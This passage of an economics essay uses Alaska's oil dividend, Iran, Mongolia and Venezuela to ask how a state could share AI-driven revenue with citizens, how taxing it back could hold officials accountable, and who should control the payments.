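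Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, wanted to give Alaskans shares in the oil income and let them decide which services were worth paying for in taxes. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian proposed something very similar for Nigeria. But Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, two years before it paid the first dividend, which was $1,000. It has no state sales tax either, so the state recovers none of the dividend money through income or sales taxes.

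Under the formula in state law, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents, including children. If the fund earned $4 billion every year, the five-year total would be $20 billion and the dividends would come to $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people. Using five years keeps one bad year in the stock market from wiping out the payment.

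Governments followed the formula for more than three decades. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. After oil prices collapsed, the state faced a deficit of more than $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not guarantee the payment, because the legislature has to approve the money every year and the governor can veto it.

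Since 2018 the state has been able to draw about 5 percent of the fund's recent average value each year, but the law doesn't set how much of this goes to residents. The legislature and governor have argued about the amount ever since. Walker dropped out of his re-election race in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends. The next year Dunleavy vetoed $130 million for the University of Alaska, about 40 percent of its state funding. He later agreed to a smaller cut spread over three years, and the legislature still refused to pay the full dividend.

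For 2026 the legislature set the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 to help with energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The old formula would have produced about $3,900, as Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, calculates. He campaigns for larger dividends and regards the difference as a tax that brings the state about $1.8 billion. (That total seems to leave out the energy payment.)

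If cutting the dividend is a tax, it is a very regressive one. A family of four loses $10,800, which is more than a fifth of a $50,000 income but only about 2 percent of a $500,000 income. Alaska could have paid the full dividend and raised the same money through an income tax, which would have cost rich families more and also taxed people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere. Whether a government keeps the money or pays it out and taxes it back can change who pays for government, as well as how visible the payment is. The earlier example didn't show this difference because everyone owed the same $6,000.

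The fund has meanwhile become the state's main source of income. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund is worth $91.9 billion and that its yearly transfer makes up about two thirds of the revenue the legislature can spend as it likes. Paying 600,000 people a $1,000 dividend uses about a sixth of a $3.8 billion transfer. A government with a large holding of AI shares might depend on investment income in much the same way.

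### Did Alaskans stop watching their government?

Scott Goldsmith, an Alaskan economist quoted by Gillies, wrote in 2002 that some people thought many residents cared about only one public issue, the size of the dividend. Devarajan and colleagues likewise report growing apathy about public spending and a gradual neglect of public services. These are impressions, and neither work measures whether the dividend made Alaskans less attentive to public issues.

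School funding offers some support for the worry. The basic amount per pupil in the state's formula was $5,930 in the 2017 budget year and $5,960 in 2024, while prices rose by more than a fifth, though the legislature sometimes added one-off grants. But the dividend also fell far below the amount set by its formula over those years, so voters did not save their cheques at the schools' expense. Both competed for the same limited money because the state would not bring back an income tax.

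Alaska's schools did better in 2026, when war raised the price of oil. Smith (2026) reported in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* that the state expected to give them $115 million from the extra revenue.

Alaskans noticed when the state kept more of the oil revenue and paid out less in dividends. The state has had to defend its use of that revenue more often than most governments that pay no dividend, but the argument was mostly about the size of the payment rather than whether the state spent the rest well. An income tax might have drawn more attention to spending, though Alaska's experience doesn't show whether it would have.

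In the IMF article *Sharing the Wealth*, Gupta, Segura-Ubiergo and Flores (2014) add that Alaska already had strong institutions when it introduced the dividend, and that the dividend has usually been worth only 3 to 6 percent of residents' income. They doubt that a corrupt government would agree to such a scheme or run it honestly. Moss replies that ordinary public spending can lose much more money. Surveys in Ghana found that half of the education money and 80 percent of the health money they traced never arrived, whereas a million fraudulent claims on a national cash payment there would waste about 4 percent.

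### Iran and Mongolia

Iran shows how a payment can lose its value when people have little power to defend it. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. It planned to fund the payments from the higher prices, not from oil exports, and did not tax them back. The government left the payment unchanged for over a decade, and in the first ten years inflation removed more than four fifths of its value. When the government raised petrol prices again in 2019, it promised new payments to most households, but protests broke out and security forces killed hundreds of people.

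In Mongolia, which had competitive elections, politicians promised citizens more mining money than the government had. Before the 2008 election, one of the two main parties promised every citizen 1 million tugriks from mining, or about $860, and the other promised 1.5 million. The big new mines were not yet producing much income, so the government borrowed against future revenue to make the payments. In 2012 it ended the universal payments and went back to a benefit for children.

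The government also gave citizens shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state coal company. Before the 2012 election it let some people, including pensioners, exchange their shares for cash. Those who kept all 1,072 of their shares waited until 2020 for their first dividend, 96,480 tugriks (about $34). In December 2022 thousands protested in the capital over alleged coal theft involving the same company. Owning shares may have made people angrier, but large-scale theft of public property can cause protests even when citizens don't own shares.

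Neither country made regular payments and taxed them, so neither tested the proposal for Nigeria. Their experience shows that elections can keep governments from neglecting payments, but can also encourage politicians to promise too much. A spending rule like Norway's would limit such promises.

### Can people withhold money the state has just paid them?

In the usual fiscal bargain, citizens have money that the government wants. If the government gave them that money, it isn't obvious why taxing some of it back would give them any power. Devarajan and Do's answer, as Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* explains, is that citizens who think officials are corrupt can refuse to pay their taxes. The more money citizens receive, the more the government loses when they refuse.

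Suppose a government gets 50 a year from oil and could collect another 20 by taxing earnings. Officials could also take 15 in bribes, but people would then refuse to pay the next year's tax. If officials value next year's money at 60 percent of this year's, losing 20 next year costs them only 12 today, so they take the bribes. People expect this and pay nothing. The government and its officials end up with 65 instead of the 70 that honest government would have brought in.

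Now suppose the government pays out 10 of its oil money and taxes that back as well. If people refused to pay their taxes, the government would lose 30, which is worth 18 to the officials, more than the bribes. People can now trust the officials and pay their taxes, so the government gets its 70 and is better off for having put some of its own money at risk.

This works only if the government wants the extra 20. When oil pays for everything a government wants to do, Devarajan and Do expect it to stay corrupt and leave people untaxed. Their solution is meant for countries where oil income is falling or costs are rising. AI revenue that kept growing would give a government no such reason to make the offer, so voters would have to insist on it while they still had enough power. AI revenue would be new, which might help. Gillies thinks payments are easier to introduce before other groups get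 used to receiving the money.

People must also be able to refuse to pay the tax. If the state deducts the $6,000 before sending anything, they have nothing to withhold. If it sends the full $10,000 and collects the tax later, a citizen who refuses to pay gains $6,000. But the government could then stop sending her money, and she would lose the $4,000 she keeps each year. By the third year, she would have lost more than she gained. Refusing gives her leverage only if the government can't stop the next payment.

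### Who controls the payment?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who have lost their economic power would depend on the government for a share of the wealth, which would give the government economic power over them. An Alaskan who loses her dividend usually still has a job, but someone whose whole income comes from the state could lose her home if an official blocked her account.

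Gupta and colleagues describe how Venezuela's social programmes received money directly from the state oil company, outside the normal budget, which gave the government more freedom to decide who got what. The government later introduced a "fatherland card" for many benefits. During the 2018 presidential election, government supporters set up stands near polling stations where voters could scan their cards, and many people expected a bonus for doing so. Paying everyone the same amount under a fixed rule would make it harder to pressure voters this way, but officials could still change the rule.

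Writing the payment into the constitution would help where courts are strong. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its Permanent Fund, and legislators have left that alone through years of deficits, but only ordinary law protects the dividend, and legislators have repeatedly paid less than its formula requires. A constitution would not help against a government that ignores judges. Since nobody knows how much AI revenue there will be, a right to an equal share of it would be safer than a permanently fixed amount.

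The state could instead give each citizen shares in AI companies. The companies would pay dividends directly to people, so a government that wanted to stop the payments would have to seize private property rather than just cut them from the budget. That is harder, but governments do it, as Argentina did in 2008 when it took over its citizens' private pension accounts and moved the money into the state system.

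People can also lose shares by selling them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply while a few businessmen acquired much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, though a person who needed money for an operation might resent it. A single distribution would also leave out children born later. Each person could instead receive shares at birth that return to the public at death.

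Independent trustees could hold the shares for everyone and pay out the income by a published formula. They would need control of the payments as well as the investments. The trustees of Alaska's Permanent Fund manage the money, but the legislature and governor decide how much residents receive, and the governor appoints the trustees. Trustees would be harder for one party to capture if they served long terms and were appointed by different bodies, such as courts, parliament and citizens chosen by lot.

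If such trustees paid out the full $10,000, the government couldn't stop the next payment to punish people who withheld their tax, and would have to pursue them one by one. It could fine a few thousand people quite easily, but if 20 million refused together, it would lose $120 billion and would probably have to negotiate. This gives people without jobs a power that an ordinary dividend doesn't, but only if the government can't order their banks to hand over the money. The trustees would also have enormous power, since they would control nearly everyone's income. Splitting the shares among several trusts would reduce that danger, and letting people move their share between trusts would give trustees a reason to treat them well.
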